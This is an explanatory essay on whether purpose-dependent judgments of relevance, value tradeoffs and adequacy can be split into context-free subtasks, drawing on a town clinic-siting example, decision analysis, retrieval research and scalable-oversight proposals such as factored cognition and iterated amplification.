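# Whether judgments of relevance, tradeoffs and "good enough" can be decomposed

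## What does it mean to split up a judgment, and when does it depend on a purpose?

Decomposition means splitting a question or task into subtasks whose answers someone then combines into an answer to the original. Managers, engineers and decision analysts have long worked this way, and more recently researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have studied it as a way to supervise work too large for one person to check. Some questions split easily. For example, several people can add up a long column of figures by each summing one section and then adding their totals together. Other questions, such as whether a fact is relevant, a tradeoff is acceptable or a result is good enough, seem to have no answer until one knows what the answer is for. Almost every practical decision involves questions like these.

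Suppose a town must choose between two sites for a clinic. The council wants the clinic to shorten its poorest patients' journey to a doctor. These patients have no cars and now spend 55 minutes on the bus. The riverside site costs €1.5 million and would cut the bus journey to 20 minutes. The hill site costs €1.2 million and would cut it to 40 minutes. The bus to the riverside site would run along a low road that floods about six days a year.

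The town clerk sends out three questions. A hydrologist receives the flood record of the low road and has to say whether it is relevant. An accountant has to say whether €1.5 million is an acceptable price, and a transport planner whether 40 minutes by bus is good enough. The clerk tells them nothing else.

The original question, which site to choose, is the root question, and every subtask exists to help answer it. The three questions are subtasks, and the replies are subanswers. Recombination is the step in which the clerk turns the subanswers into a recommendation. A subtask is context-free when the person doing it sees neither the root question nor the other subtasks, as here. The purpose is what the town will use the answer to the root question for, including what would count as success. A hydrologist who learned that the town was comparing two clinic sites would know the root question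 but might not know the purpose, since towns want clinics for various reasons.

### Why withhold the context?

Keeping the workers in the dark looks perverse, but it buys a good deal. A context-free subtask is cheap, because nobody has to learn the whole problem before starting. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, found that reading and summarising an entire book took a person over 50 times as long as summarising one piece. Machines show a similar saving. In *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026), nine language models, from a very small one to one near the frontier, scored the same on the subtasks split off from a larger job, so that a small model did at about a tenth of the cost. On the one task that would not decompose, scores still depended on the strength of the model. (The split-off subtasks were deterministic ones, which is the easy case.)

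But even if each piece of a task takes little work, the whole task may still take a lot. Ought (2018), a non-profit research organisation that ran early trials with human volunteers, reported that reading-comprehension questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when split up.

Context-free subtasks can also run in parallel, since none of them needs another's answer. They are easier to check too, because a reviewer needs only the subtask, its materials and the reply. The tutorial version of Ought's *Factored Cognition* gives this as the reason for splitting up the reasoning of language models, since a supervisor can then judge each step as well as the final result. This helps only if someone can verify each step's answer on the spot, which is often possible in mathematics but, according to the review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), often not possible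 in open-ended work by AI agents.

The last attraction is reuse. Ought built a program called Affable that stored the steps people took to answer a question and repeated them when the same situation came up again. After its developer worked through two small expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal formal language for computation, the stored steps were enough to evaluate every later expression with no human help. This works because an expression has the same value no matter who asks for it or why. But the accountant's reply, "yes, €1.5 million is acceptable", depends on what the plot is for, so it may be wrong for a council that wants the same plot for a car park.

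### Same facts, different purpose, different answer

A judgment is purpose-dependent if its correct answer can change when the purpose changes but the facts about the thing judged stay the same. In symbols, let *J*(*f*, *p*) be the correct answer given the facts *f* and the purpose *p*. The judgment is purpose-dependent if *J*(*f*, *p*) ≠ *J*(*f*, *q*) for some facts *f* and purposes *p* and *q*.

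All three of the clerk's questions meet the definition. The flood record is relevant if the patients come by bus along the low road, but it would be irrelevant if the council wanted a surgical centre for people who drive in from the county by an upper road. Paying €300,000 more than the alternative may be worthwhile if the council wants to cut the journeys of people without cars, but it makes no sense if the council only needs to meet a legal duty to open a clinic somewhere in town. Forty minutes is a clear improvement for a routine appointment but far too long for an emergency ward.

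The length of the access road, by contrast, does not depend on the purpose. A surveyor might ask whether to measure to the gate or to the door, but once the clerk has settled that, the answer is 340 metres for a clinic, a car park or a fire station. The purpose determines only whether the length is worth asking for, so the clerk can put the question to a stranger unchanged.

A question can depend on a purpose even if some instances of it can be answered without knowing that purpose. A price of €50 million would be unacceptable for any purpose the town could plausibly have, and if one site were cheaper, nearer and drier than the other, the accountant could approve it without knowing anything about the patients. A judge who doesn't know the purpose will therefore often be right. This makes experiments in this area easy to misread, because a high score on easy cases is weak evidence that the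 purpose was unnecessary.

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether judges agree more about which of two replies is better when they know who is asking and what that person wants. The researchers took 3,580 queries from sets used to compare language models. About 27% were closed-ended, like "What is the capital of France?" For 1,881 queries, three language models all agreed that a good reply would need more context. "Is coffee good for you?" has one good answer for most people and another for someone with high blood pressure. Judges then chose between two replies to such a query, either with no added context or with invented questions and answers about the asker and what the asker wanted. The added context raised agreement by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points among human judges and 3 to 10 among model judges, and it changed the winner in some comparisons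 between two models.

The change of winner is the more informative result, because it means that judges without context reached a different verdict, not just a noisier one. The rise in agreement is harder to interpret. Human judges who saw the context had to start by checking each reply against every item in it, and a shared checklist may increase agreement whatever it contains. The added context also covered more than purpose in the sense used here. It included whether the asker was learning a programming tool for work or as a hobby, which is a purpose, but also the asker's age and location.

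### The aim, the exchange rate and the other answers

In the clinic case, telling people what their subtask is for could mean giving them the aim, the rate at which the town would trade one good for another, or the answers to the other subtasks. These differ greatly in how easy they are to give.

The hydrologist doesn't know what the clinic is for, but one sentence can explain that it will serve patients who arrive by bus. Some current methods routinely state the purpose in this way. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure in which a language model states the overall objective, divides the task, and explains to a human rater why each subtask matters. Raters who used this procedure were right 64.5% of the time, compared with 62.5% for unaided raters. The comparison covers the whole procedure, including pre-filled answers, so it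 cannot show how much stating the objective contributed.

The accountant needs an exchange rate between money and time as well as the aim. Someone who knows only that the clinic should shorten journeys can tell that 20 minutes is better than 40, but not whether the difference is worth €300,000. Suppose the poorest patients would make 6,000 single journeys a year for 20 years. Saving 20 minutes on each comes to 2,000 hours a year, or 40,000 hours in all, so the extra €300,000 works out at €7.50 an hour, ignoring interest. The higher price is acceptable if the council values an hour of these patients' time at more than that. A single number might therefore be enough for the accountant, provided that the council values every minute saved equally. It may not, since the first ten minutes off a long journey could well matter more than the last ten.

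Then the hydrologist reports that the bus company will not use the low road until the town raises it, at a cost of €200,000. The riverside site now costs €500,000 more than the hill site, or €12.50 for each hour saved, which is above the accountant's rate of €10. The accountant knew the aim and the rate and did the arithmetic correctly, but the answer is now wrong because the accountant lacked the result of another subtask. The transport planner has a milder version of the same problem, because 40 minutes looks good enough against today's 55 but less so once someone mentions a site at 20.

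No instruction written at the start could have included the €200,000, because nobody had worked it out yet. The aim and the exchange rate can, at least in principle, stay fixed, but the other answers change as the work proceeds. One response is to do less of the work in parallel. Wu and colleagues describe a general procedure in which the program hands out one subtask at a time, so that a later subtask can depend on the result of an earlier one.

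### Three proposals from AI research

Much of the recent interest in these questions comes from researchers who want to build or supervise AI systems by splitting up thought, though people disagree about whether that can work.

Factored cognition is Ought's name for solving hard problems by combining small, mostly context-free contributions from people who do not know the big picture. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes at a computer to answer a question, and you can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes but works so fast that its reply seems immediate, and each has 100 assistants of its own, and so on. The puzzle is which questions you still couldn't answer. Ought's practical motive was to get training data for machines that would learn to deliberate by imitating people, and the only concrete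 way it knew to record deliberation was to break it into many little tasks with narrow contexts. In its early trials, Ought came to prefer limiting text rather than time, for instance to 400 characters in and 400 out for each worker. The contributions are only "mostly" context-free because that limit leaves room for a sentence about the aim, though not for everyone else's findings. Ought later tried the idea with judges who each saw one step of an argument.

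Iterated amplification turns the thought experiment into a training method. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts with a human expert *H* and a machine learner *X* that at first answers at random. To answer a question, *H* poses subquestions to copies of *X*, one at a time, and then composes an answer from the replies. *X* then trains on the answers that *H* and the copies produced together. Once *X* has learned to answer simple questions, *H* can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which *X* then learns from in turn. The method has no outside score, so what counts as a good answer is implicit in how *H* chooses the subquestions and combines the replies.

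The paper's main example, comparing two designs for a public transit system, resembles the clinic example. The subquestions ask how useful each design is, what it costs and what could go wrong. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that combining the answers takes value judgments, such as which risks to accept, and hope that *X* will learn these along with everything else. Their outline suggests that some value judgments come before the final step. The branch on costs includes the subtask of deciding how to trade immediate costs against distant ones, part of which is to evaluate "our intrinsic time preferences". A copy of *X* working on that part needs an exchange rate, just as the accountant does.

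The experiments in Christiano and colleagues' paper avoid the problem. They cover five algorithmic tasks, and a hand-coded program, not a person, splits them up. One task is to find where an element ends up after a fixed reshuffling *σ* has acted on it many times. The program splits this task by the rule *σ*²ᵏ(*x*) = *σ*ᵏ(*σ*ᵏ(*x*)), which means that applying the reshuffling 2*k* times is the same as applying it *k* times and then *k* times again. The answer to each half doesn't depend on what anyone wants it for. The paper says these results provide no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

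Recursive reward modelling splits up the evaluation of work but not its production. In ordinary reward modelling, a person gives feedback on what an AI agent does, a second model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent trains to score well on the predictions. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, propose that when the outcome is too complex for the person to judge, agents trained earlier on narrower tasks should help. For example, a person could assess a machine-written fantasy novel without reading all of it. These agents would summarise the plot, check the spelling, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose, and the person would combine their reports into a verdict. Leike and colleagues regard the scheme as a form of iterated amplification, and it assumes that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than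 producing it.

They also require the split to be exhaustive. If no assistant looks at some aspect of the novel, the agent may push that aspect in an arbitrary and unwanted direction. Even if every subtask were context-free, the person writing the subtasks would need to know the aim in order to cover everything that matters. The town clerk, for example, could not have known to ask about the low road without knowing that the patients come by bus.

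It is still unclear how far real tasks can be split up this way. Wu and colleagues called this an open question and noted that the method assumes people can complete the parts independently. The later paper *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) presents a method for tasks that are "not easily decomposable", which divides the supervision among specialists by field instead of dividing the task. In our example, the surveyor can measure the access road independently, but the accountant can no longer work independently once the hydrologist's report arrives.

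## Can the relevance of a piece of information be judged on its own?

The hydrologist in the clinic example could have judged the flood record with one more sentence about patients who come by bus. Suppose the clerk goes further and tells every worker the purpose, the options and the consequences of a mistake, then gives each one a single document to read alone and asks whether it is relevant. Two competent workers can each be right about their own document and still leave the clerk with no basis for a decision.

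### What it means for information to matter

Information is relevant to a decision if learning it could change the best choice. Ronald Howard, a Stanford professor who helped to found decision analysis, turned this idea into a quantity in 1966. The value of information is how much better one can expect to decide after learning something than before. If *a* is an action, *u*(*a*) is how good its result is and *I* is the information, then

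*V*(*I*) = E[ maxₐ E(*u*(*a*) | *I*) ] − maxₐ E(*u*(*a*)).

The first term is the average result of picking the best action after learning *I*, and the second is the average result of picking without knowing *I*.

*The Value of Information in War* gives the classic example of a day with a 10% chance of heavy rain that would ruin a $500 suit. Going out without an umbrella therefore costs $50 on average. If an umbrella costs $20, the best choice without a forecast is to buy one. With a perfect forecast, one would buy it only when rain was coming, spending $2 on average, so the forecast is worth $18. If the umbrella cost $600, nobody would buy it to save a $500 suit, and the same forecast would be worth nothing.

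*V*(*I*) is never negative for anyone free to ignore what they learn. It is zero exactly when the action that looks best now would still be best after every possible finding.

Philosophers of probability use a weaker notion of relevance. John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), called a fact irrelevant to a hypothesis if adding it to what one already knows does not change the probability of the hypothesis. Rudolf Carnap developed the idea in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). A fact *e* is positively relevant to a hypothesis *h*, given background knowledge *b*, when *P*(*h* | *e*, *b*) > *P*(*h* | *b*), and negatively relevant when the probability falls. A fact can be relevant in this sense without affecting any decision. Learning that the low road floods seven days a year instead of six makes it more likely that a patient will miss an appointment, but it probably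 doesn't change which site is better. Any fact that does change the best choice must be relevant in this sense, because it can only do so by changing the probability of something the choice depends on.

Keynes saw a difficulty in his own definition. Suppose a report reveals that a road is lower than people thought but has better drains. The two findings could cancel out in an estimate of whether the road will flood, and the report would then count as irrelevant although each finding matters. He therefore proposed a stricter test, on which a fact is irrelevant only if nothing that follows from it would change the probability either. Carnap pointed out that this test makes practically every new fact relevant to every open question. For any fact *e* and hypothesis *h*, it follows from *e* that "*e* or *h*" is true, and learning just that makes *h* more probable, unless "*e* or *h*" was already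 certain. Anyone who tells a worker to keep whatever might matter in some way will have much the same problem.

Both the probability and the value depend on *b*, what the judge already knows. A worker who sees only one document has a different *b* from the clerk, who will have all of them.

### Two documents that are worthless apart

Suppose the riverside site has an eastern and a western parcel. The town knows that one of them floods but not which, and building on the wrong one would cost €400,000 in repairs. An old record gives the number of the parcel that floods. On today's map the eastern parcel is number 1 and the western one number 2, but the land registry may have swapped the numbers since someone wrote the record. A memo settles whether it did. Before anyone opens the memo, the chance of a swap is even, which leaves four equally likely cases.

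| Number in the flood record | Did the registry swap the numbers? | Parcel that floods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | East |
| 1 | Yes | West |
| 2 | No | West |
| 2 | Yes | East |

Someone who reads only the record or only the memo is left with two rows, one for each parcel, and so picks the dry parcel half the time. Someone who reads both is always right. Guessing costs the town €200,000 on average. Either document alone leaves that cost unchanged and so is worth €0, but the two together eliminate it and so are worth €200,000.

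Two careful judges in separate rooms will each report that their document is worthless, and each will be correct, because the documents are useful only together. The clerk discards both, and the town's decision is no better than a coin toss. A clerk who buys documents one at a time, and only when the next one alone would be worth its price, never buys any. A fuller statement of the purpose wouldn't have helped, because both judges knew the purpose and lacked only the other document.

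The problem doesn't depend on the even chance, which just keeps the figures simple. If the chance of a swap were only 10%, the record alone would be right nine times in ten and worth €160,000. The memo alone would still be worth nothing, so its judge would still discard it, and the town would lose an expected €40,000.

The same thing can happen with ordinary sums of money, where neither document is a key to the other. At the accountant's rate of €10 an hour, the riverside site saves €400,000 worth of patients' time for an extra €300,000, so it leads by €100,000 before the hydrologist reports. Suppose a soil survey and a drainage survey each have an independent 50% chance of revealing €60,000 of extra work there. If the town does only the soil survey and it reveals the extra work, the expected extra cost is €90,000 (€60,000 for the soil and an average of €30,000 for the drains), so riverside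 still leads. The same is true of the drainage survey, so either survey alone is worth nothing because it could not change the choice. Together they will reveal €120,000 of extra work one time in four, and the hill site is then better by €20,000, so the pair is worth €5,000. The surveys' relevance doesn't add up the way the costs do, because the choice changes only when the total passes €100,000.

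Two documents can also be worth less together than the sum of their separate values. Suppose the town's insurer and the water authority each have a reliable plan that shows the flooding parcel's position, so nobody needs its number. Either plan alone is worth €200,000, and so are the two together. If separate judges valued the plans and a clerk added up their figures, the total would be twice the true value. Paying for both plans wastes some money. Choosing both does more harm if the council has time to read only two documents, because the second plan then takes the place of a document with new information.

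### How document search met the problem

People who build search engines have to judge relevance millions of times, and the easiest way is to judge one document at a time. For years their guiding rule was the probability ranking principle, which holds that a system should list documents in order of the probability that each is relevant or useful. In *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR* (1977), Robertson showed that the principle is justified under certain assumptions and fails without them. Robertson concluded that the major problem seemed to be its treatment of each document as independent of the rest.

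For example, suppose a clerk searches an archive for "Mill Lane". The town has a Mill Lane and so does a nearby village, and the search program correctly estimates a 60% chance that the clerk means the one in town. Each page about the town's lane then has a 60% chance of being useful, and each page about the village's has a 40% chance. Ranking by probability fills the first ten places with pages about the town's lane, so the clerk finds nothing useful there four times in ten. If the clerk needs only one good page, nine pages about one lane and one about the other would be enough every time.

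Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed a remedy called maximal marginal relevance. Their program builds the list one document at a time. At each step it scores every remaining document *d* against the query *Q* and against the documents *s* already on the list:

score(*d*) = *λ* · Sim₁(*d*, *Q*) − (1 − *λ*) · maxₛ Sim₂(*d*, *s*).

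Sim₁ and Sim₂ measure how alike two texts are, and the program adds whichever document scores highest. With *λ* = 1 it ranks documents by relevance alone, and with *λ* = 0 by variety alone. Suppose a flood report with a relevance of 0.9 is first on the list. A near-copy has a relevance of 0.88 and a similarity to the first report of 0.95, while a bus timetable has a relevance of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.1. At *λ* = 0.7 the near-copy scores 0.616 − 0.285 = 0.331 and the timetable scores 0.42 − 0.03 = 0.39, so the program adds the timetable next.

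The evidence for the method was thin at first. In a pilot, four of five undergraduates chose it over standard ranking for a search task. When Carbonell and Goldstein used it to pick sentences for summaries of single articles, they found no statistically significant difference in precision between *λ* = 1, 0.7 and 0.3. They saw the clearest benefit in summaries of many news stories at once, where the ten best-matching passages repeated one another heavily.

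Maximal marginal relevance doesn't judge documents in isolation, since each document's score depends on what is already on the list. But it accounts only for redundancy. The formula subtracts points for overlap and never adds any for documents that have to be read together. A memo about parcel numbers has little in common with a query about flooding, so it would score badly even with the flood record at the top of the list. Similar wording is also only a rough guide to redundancy. Two surveys that disagree about which parcel floods may share nearly every word, but the council would want to see both.

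### On the topic, or useful for the answer?

The same issue arises again in retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches passages and a language model uses them to write an answer. Because the reader is now a model, researchers can run it with and without a passage to measure what the passage contributes. Researchers in this field distinguish relevance from utility, which earlier work on search often conflated. *Distilling a Small Utility-Based Passage Selector to Enhance Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) defines relevance as a match in topic between query and passage, and utility as the passage's usefulness for producing an accurate and complete answer. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) gives an overview of work on "utility-centric" retrieval.

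Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2025), in *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?*, measured how closely the relevance of documents correlates with their utility to a language model. They gave Llama-3-8B, a small model, 97 questions for which human assessors had already graded many documents by relevance. They defined utility as the relative change in the quality of the model's answer when it was given the documents. The correlation was positive but small, and it shrank as they added more documents. On the 43 questions from 2019, documents judged relevant improved the answers by about 10% with two documents and 15% with fifteen. Documents judged irrelevant made the answers up to 4% worse or left them almost unchanged.

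Some highly relevant sets of documents helped very little, but Tian and colleagues found no case of irrelevant documents helping a lot. This is only weak evidence that a document must match the topic to help, because they scored each answer by its similarity to the documents that the assessors had marked relevant. That measure could easily miss help from other documents.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested passages one by one. They defined the utility of a passage *d* for a model *L* on a question *q* as

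*u*(*d*; *L*, *q*) = Acc(*L*(*q*, *d*)) − Acc(*L*(*q*, ∅)),

which is the model's accuracy with the passage minus its accuracy with none. This is close to Howard's definition, with a right answer in place of a good decision. The researchers compared passages that passed this test with passages that human annotators had marked as evidence. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with short factual answers, two of the four models scored as follows.

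| Passages given to the model | Llama 3.1-8B, % correct | Qwen3-32B, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 34.5 |
| The top 20 from a search | 58.1 | 64.1 |
| The top 20 plus the human-marked passages | 61.2 | 67.4 |
| The human-marked passages only | 70.5 | 73.6 |
| Only passages that help this model individually | 80.3 | 82.2 |

The bottom row is an upper limit that a real system could not reach, because the researchers needed the right answers to pick those passages. Still, on two of the three question sets they compared, only about half of the human-marked passages helped any given model. Sometimes the model could already answer without the passage, and sometimes it seemed unable to use the text. Passages picked for one model also helped other models less than the human-marked ones did. The value of a passage therefore depends on what its reader already knows, as *b* in Carnap's formula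 would suggest.

A passage's relevance also depends on the passages that accompany it. Llama 3.1-8B answered 70.5% of the questions correctly from the human-marked passages alone, but only 61.2% from those same passages plus the top 20 from the search. On questions taken from Bing's search logs, the same addition cut its accuracy from 60.3% to 41.4%. The model evidently couldn't ignore the extra text, which is why *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (2025) gives distracting passages a negative utility.

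All the same, Zhang and colleagues judge each passage alone, and they acknowledge that their definition leaves out passages that complement or duplicate one another. If we apply their formula to the parcels, the flood record gets a utility of zero and so does the memo. They kept their comparison with human-marked passages to questions that need only one passage. They later built a larger test of whether models can pick out their own useful passages, and this does include questions that may need several. But when they scored the picks, they left out every question for which no single passage helped. A question like the one about the parcels would never reach that part of the test. Even on the questions that remained, the best selection method for each model had an overall F1 score of only 50 to 54%. (F1 combines the share of picks that were useful with the share of useful passages picked.)

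Judging passages separately is attractive because it takes less computation. According to *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, writing an answer of *g* tokens (word fragments) from *k* passages of *w* tokens each takes on the order of *gk*²*w*² steps, while rating the passages separately takes *kw*². For 20 passages and an answer of 50 tokens, rating them separately takes about a thousandth as many steps. Testing every combination of the 20 passages would take more than a million runs.

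### Could anything be relevant to anything?

The memo about parcel numbers is in the land registry's files and has nothing to do with floods, so how would anyone know to look for it? Philosophers have debated a general form of this question, called the frame problem.

The name "frame problem" comes from a narrower puzzle in logic. AI researchers wanted to write formulas from which a program could work out that painting a box changes its colour but not its position. Stating every such non-effect takes almost *M* × *N* formulas for *M* actions and *N* properties, or nearly 100,000 for 100 actions and 1,000 properties. Researchers have more or less solved this version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*. Their solutions assume that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary.

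The wider problem is how anyone confines their thinking to what is relevant. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard. It can now fill the cup, which matters if its job is to make tea, and the shelf under the cup is now clear, which matters if its job is to clean the cupboard. If there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. Which facts the robot should reconsider therefore depends on its purpose and on other facts, such as whether the cup held a spoon.

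Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, made the strongest claims about this. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argued that general reasoning has two awkward features, which *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind* (Ludwig and Schneider, 2008) sets out clearly. General reasoning is isotropic, meaning that any belief is potentially relevant to any other. It is also "Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. Quine, meaning that some properties of a belief depend on the whole body of beliefs around it. For instance, the news that there will be no wind tomorrow greatly complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but not a plan to fly there. Fodor concluded that a mind can't work only by computing on sentence-like symbols, because a symbol has the same form in every plan but its effect varies from plan to plan.

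Ludwig and Schneider reply that the same contribution can have different results in different places. In an example they borrow from Fodor, adding "John loves Mary" to a text makes an odd total of words even and an even total odd, but the sentence contributes three words in either case. They also measure the complexity of a figure made of squares by its number of sides. Adding a square can turn a six-sided figure into a four-sided one, while adding the same square to another figure gives it more sides. In both examples, fixed properties of the piece and its surroundings together explain the result. Ludwig and Schneider regard it as an empirical question whether thinking ever needs more than this, and they doubt that it does.

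The word count works like the parcel example. Three extra words turn odd into even and even into odd, just as a swap turns east into west and west into east. A worker who sees only "John loves Mary" can be sure it has three words, but can't say whether the whole text will be odd or even. Similarly, a worker who sees only the memo can report whether the registry swapped the numbers, but can't say whether that matters. Workers can therefore report a document's content separately even where they can't judge its relevance separately.

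This reply doesn't address isotropy, as Ludwig and Schneider acknowledge. A machine still seems to need to go through every fact it has to find the ones that bear on a decision. They call this an unsolved empirical puzzle, not a proof that computation can't do it. Samuels (2018), in *Classical computational models*, points out that people can't survey all their beliefs either, because they lack the time and computing power. They must use some less demanding process, although many doubt that it is a classical computation. Samuels had argued earlier, in *Classical computationalism and the many problems of cognitive relevance* (2010), that some versions of the problem exaggerate how good people are at finding what is relevant, and that others are hard research questions, not objections.

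Even if any piece of information could be relevant to a problem, it doesn't follow that every piece must be examined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of web search, where an index finds every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" in a fraction of a second without reading billions of others. But it adds that an index is useful only once someone has thought of the right words, and how anyone would work out that bananas and mandolins bear on the problem remains a mystery.

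In the parcel example, a person can find the relevant memo without a full survey. Someone who reads "parcel 1 floods" has a number but needs a place, so the obvious next step is to ask which parcel is number 1, and a search on parcel numbers turns up the memo. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built this kind of search into their early General Problem Solver, which, as Samuels describes it, repeatedly reduced the difference between the present state and the goal. The search can miss a relevant fact if nothing prompts the person to look for it. If the council had raised the eastern parcel by two metres last year, nothing in the flood record would lead anyone to ask about it. The search also requires a worker who can ask for more documents and has somewhere to look. People who find what is relevant without a full survey draw on a lifetime of their own beliefs, so their success is little evidence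 that a stranger with one document could give a reliable yes or no.

### Which relevance questions survive splitting?

A lone worker can reliably judge an item's relevance when the clerk has stated the decision and the item's value doesn't depend on the other items. Separate decisions are the clearest case. Suppose the town is also choosing a photocopier supplier. The flood record bears only on the clinic and the price list only on the copiers, so the value of having both is the sum of their separate values. This holds as long as the two choices don't compete for the same money and neither document contains information about the other choice.

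Relevance can also be judged one passage at a time when a single passage can answer the question. If the clerk asks when the low road last flooded, a worker who sees only one page can tell whether it gives a date. If several pages give the same date, the clerk loses only some reading time.

Within a single decision, a worker who knows how far ahead the leading option is can sometimes safely dismiss an item. For example, a €50 filing fee can't overturn a lead of €100,000. But the worker also needs to know that the other pending items couldn't reduce the lead to almost nothing, which is what went wrong with the two surveys.

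If the items may interact, the clerk can still split up the reading by asking for content instead of a verdict. The two surveyors can each report "€60,000 of extra work", and the readers of the record and the memo can each send a one-line summary. The clerk can then see how the items bear on each other, which no single reader could. This works well for two documents, but with ten thousand the clerk has to choose which of the ten thousand lines to compare. That choice is itself a judgment of relevance, and nobody can make it from one line alone.

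## Can a tradeoff be settled without knowing the rest of the decision?

The accountant in the clinic example needed a rate at which the council would exchange money for patients' time. Few councils keep such a rate on file, so a clerk who wanted one would probably ask the councillors how important cost is compared with travel time, write down "60% cost, 40% time" and give those weights to whoever scores the sites. The weights have no definite meaning until someone says how much cost and how much time are at stake, so the councillors can't set them as a separate subtask without that information.

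### The same weights can pick either site

Suppose a larger town nearby is planning its own clinic. Site A costs €4.2 million and leaves the poorest patients with a 40-minute journey. Site B costs €5 million and cuts that journey to 10 minutes. The councillors give cost a weight of 0.6 and journey time a weight of 0.4. A scorer then rates each site from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) on cost and on time, according to where it falls in the range for each. Journeys run from 10 to 40 minutes, so A scores 0 on time and B scores 1. The scorer multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results.

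The planners expect to pay between €4 million and €5 million, so the scorer initially uses that as the cost range. Then a landowner offers a third plot for €10 million, with a 25-minute journey, and the scorer extends the range to €10 million.

| Range of costs | Site A | Site B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| €4 million to €5 million | 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.48 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 | A |
| €4 million to €10 million | 0.6 × 0.97 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.58 | 0.6 × 0.83 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.90 | B |

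The €10 million plot scores only 0.20, so nobody would choose it, but adding it reverses the choice between sites A and B, even though neither site has changed and the councillors' weights are the same. Going from worst to best on time adds 0.4 to a site's score, and doing so on cost adds 0.6, so 30 minutes is worth two-thirds of the range of costs. Adding the plot widens that range from €1 million to €6 million, which raises the value of 30 minutes from €0.67 million to €4 million. Site B costs €0.8 million more than site A, so site A wins before the plot is added and site B wins afterwards.

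Any method that takes a weighted average of scores has this property. The usual formula for the value of an option *a* is

*v*(*a*) = *k*₁*v*₁(*a*) + *k*₂*v*₂(*a*) + … + *k*ₙ*v*ₙ(*a*),

where each *v*ᵢ is the option's score on one attribute, such as cost, and each *k*ᵢ is that attribute's weight. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* makes the general point that if the weights stay constant, the final ranking depends on the scales that someone chose for the scores. *A Comparison of Weighting Methods in Power Plant Siting* (1980) gives the condition that weights have to meet, which is that each must be proportional to the value of a one-unit change on its own scale. Otherwise the weights misstate the tradeoffs that the decision maker would accept.

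*Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value tradeoff as the gain needed on one objective to make up for doing less well on another. By that definition the councillors haven't stated a tradeoff, because "60% to 40%" includes neither an amount of money nor a number of minutes. They could all agree on the weights and still disagree about whether half an hour is worth €4 million.

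### Weighing the swing

The standard remedy is swing weighting, in which people compare the improvement from worst to best on one criterion with the improvement from worst to best on another. The British government's guide for its analysts, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), sets out the steps. The best option on each criterion scores 100 and the worst scores 0. The group then picks the criterion on which the difference between best and worst matters most and gives it a weight of 100. The other criteria are weighted relative to that one, so a criterion on which the difference matters half as much gets 50. The analyst then turns the weights into percentages and adds up each option's weighted scores.

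The guide tells analysts not to derive weights from importance alone. In its example, a family buying a car cares a great deal about safety, but if every car on their list has about the same safety score, safety should have a low weight because it does little to distinguish the cars.

In the larger town, the clerk would ask the councillors to imagine a site that costs €5 million and takes 40 minutes to reach, and to say whether they would rather cut the cost to €4 million or the journey to 10 minutes. If they find the two improvements equally good, cost and time each get a weight of 0.5, and site B wins by 0.50 to 0.40. When the €10 million plot is added, the swing in cost becomes €6 million. If each million counts the same, that swing matters six times as much as the swing in time, so the weights become 6/7 and 1/7. Site B now wins by 0.857 to 0.829. Its lead is still worth €200,000 and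 looks smaller only because the scale has changed.

The correct weight for cost rose from 0.5 to 0.86, but the councillors' actual preference stayed at €1 million for 30 minutes. A clerk who wants to send the tradeoff to someone who won't see the other sites should therefore send the preference in euros and minutes and leave out the weights, which are safe to send only with the ranges they belong to. People working on separate parts of the decision can then use the preference as a price.

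### Do people adjust their weights?

The theory requires people to change their weights when the range changes. Researchers have measured how much people adjust with an index that is 0 for no adjustment and 1 for full adjustment.

Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the range of outcomes on an attribute and used two methods to measure the weights people gave to attributes. In the direct ratio method, people say how many times as important one attribute is as another. In the regression method, researchers infer the weights statistically from people's judgments. With both methods, the weights changed too little when the range changed, though regression did somewhat better. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, collected figures from this and similar studies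 for the proportion of the necessary adjustment that people made. The proportion ran from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) compared three ways of asking in two experiments. Monat gives the results as follows.

| What people had to judge | Range sensitivity (ideal = 1) |
|---|---|
| How important each attribute is | 0.12 |
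| How much each swing from worst to best matters | 0.62 |
| How much of one attribute they would give up for another | 0.63 to 0.78 |

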